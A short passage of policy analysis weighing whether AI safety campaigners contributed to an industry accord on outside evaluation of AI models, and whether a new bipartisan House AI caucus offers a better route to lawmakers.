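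Campaigners may have contributed to the accord. Two weeks earlier Trump had called fears about AI a hoax, and by the end of the month he wanted companies to sign something. But Dario Amodei had called for outside evaluators on 12 September, and Sam Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to them, so two of the six signatories were already moving toward outside evaluation. The accord may also have been meant to make binding laws look unnecessary. Records of who proposed it and when would help distinguish these explanations.

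In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues say it already has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills. Zelizer's briefings as a caucus staffer raised support for bills, so the new caucus could be a better route to lawmakers than more cold emails, if its staff are willing to use the campaigners' material.
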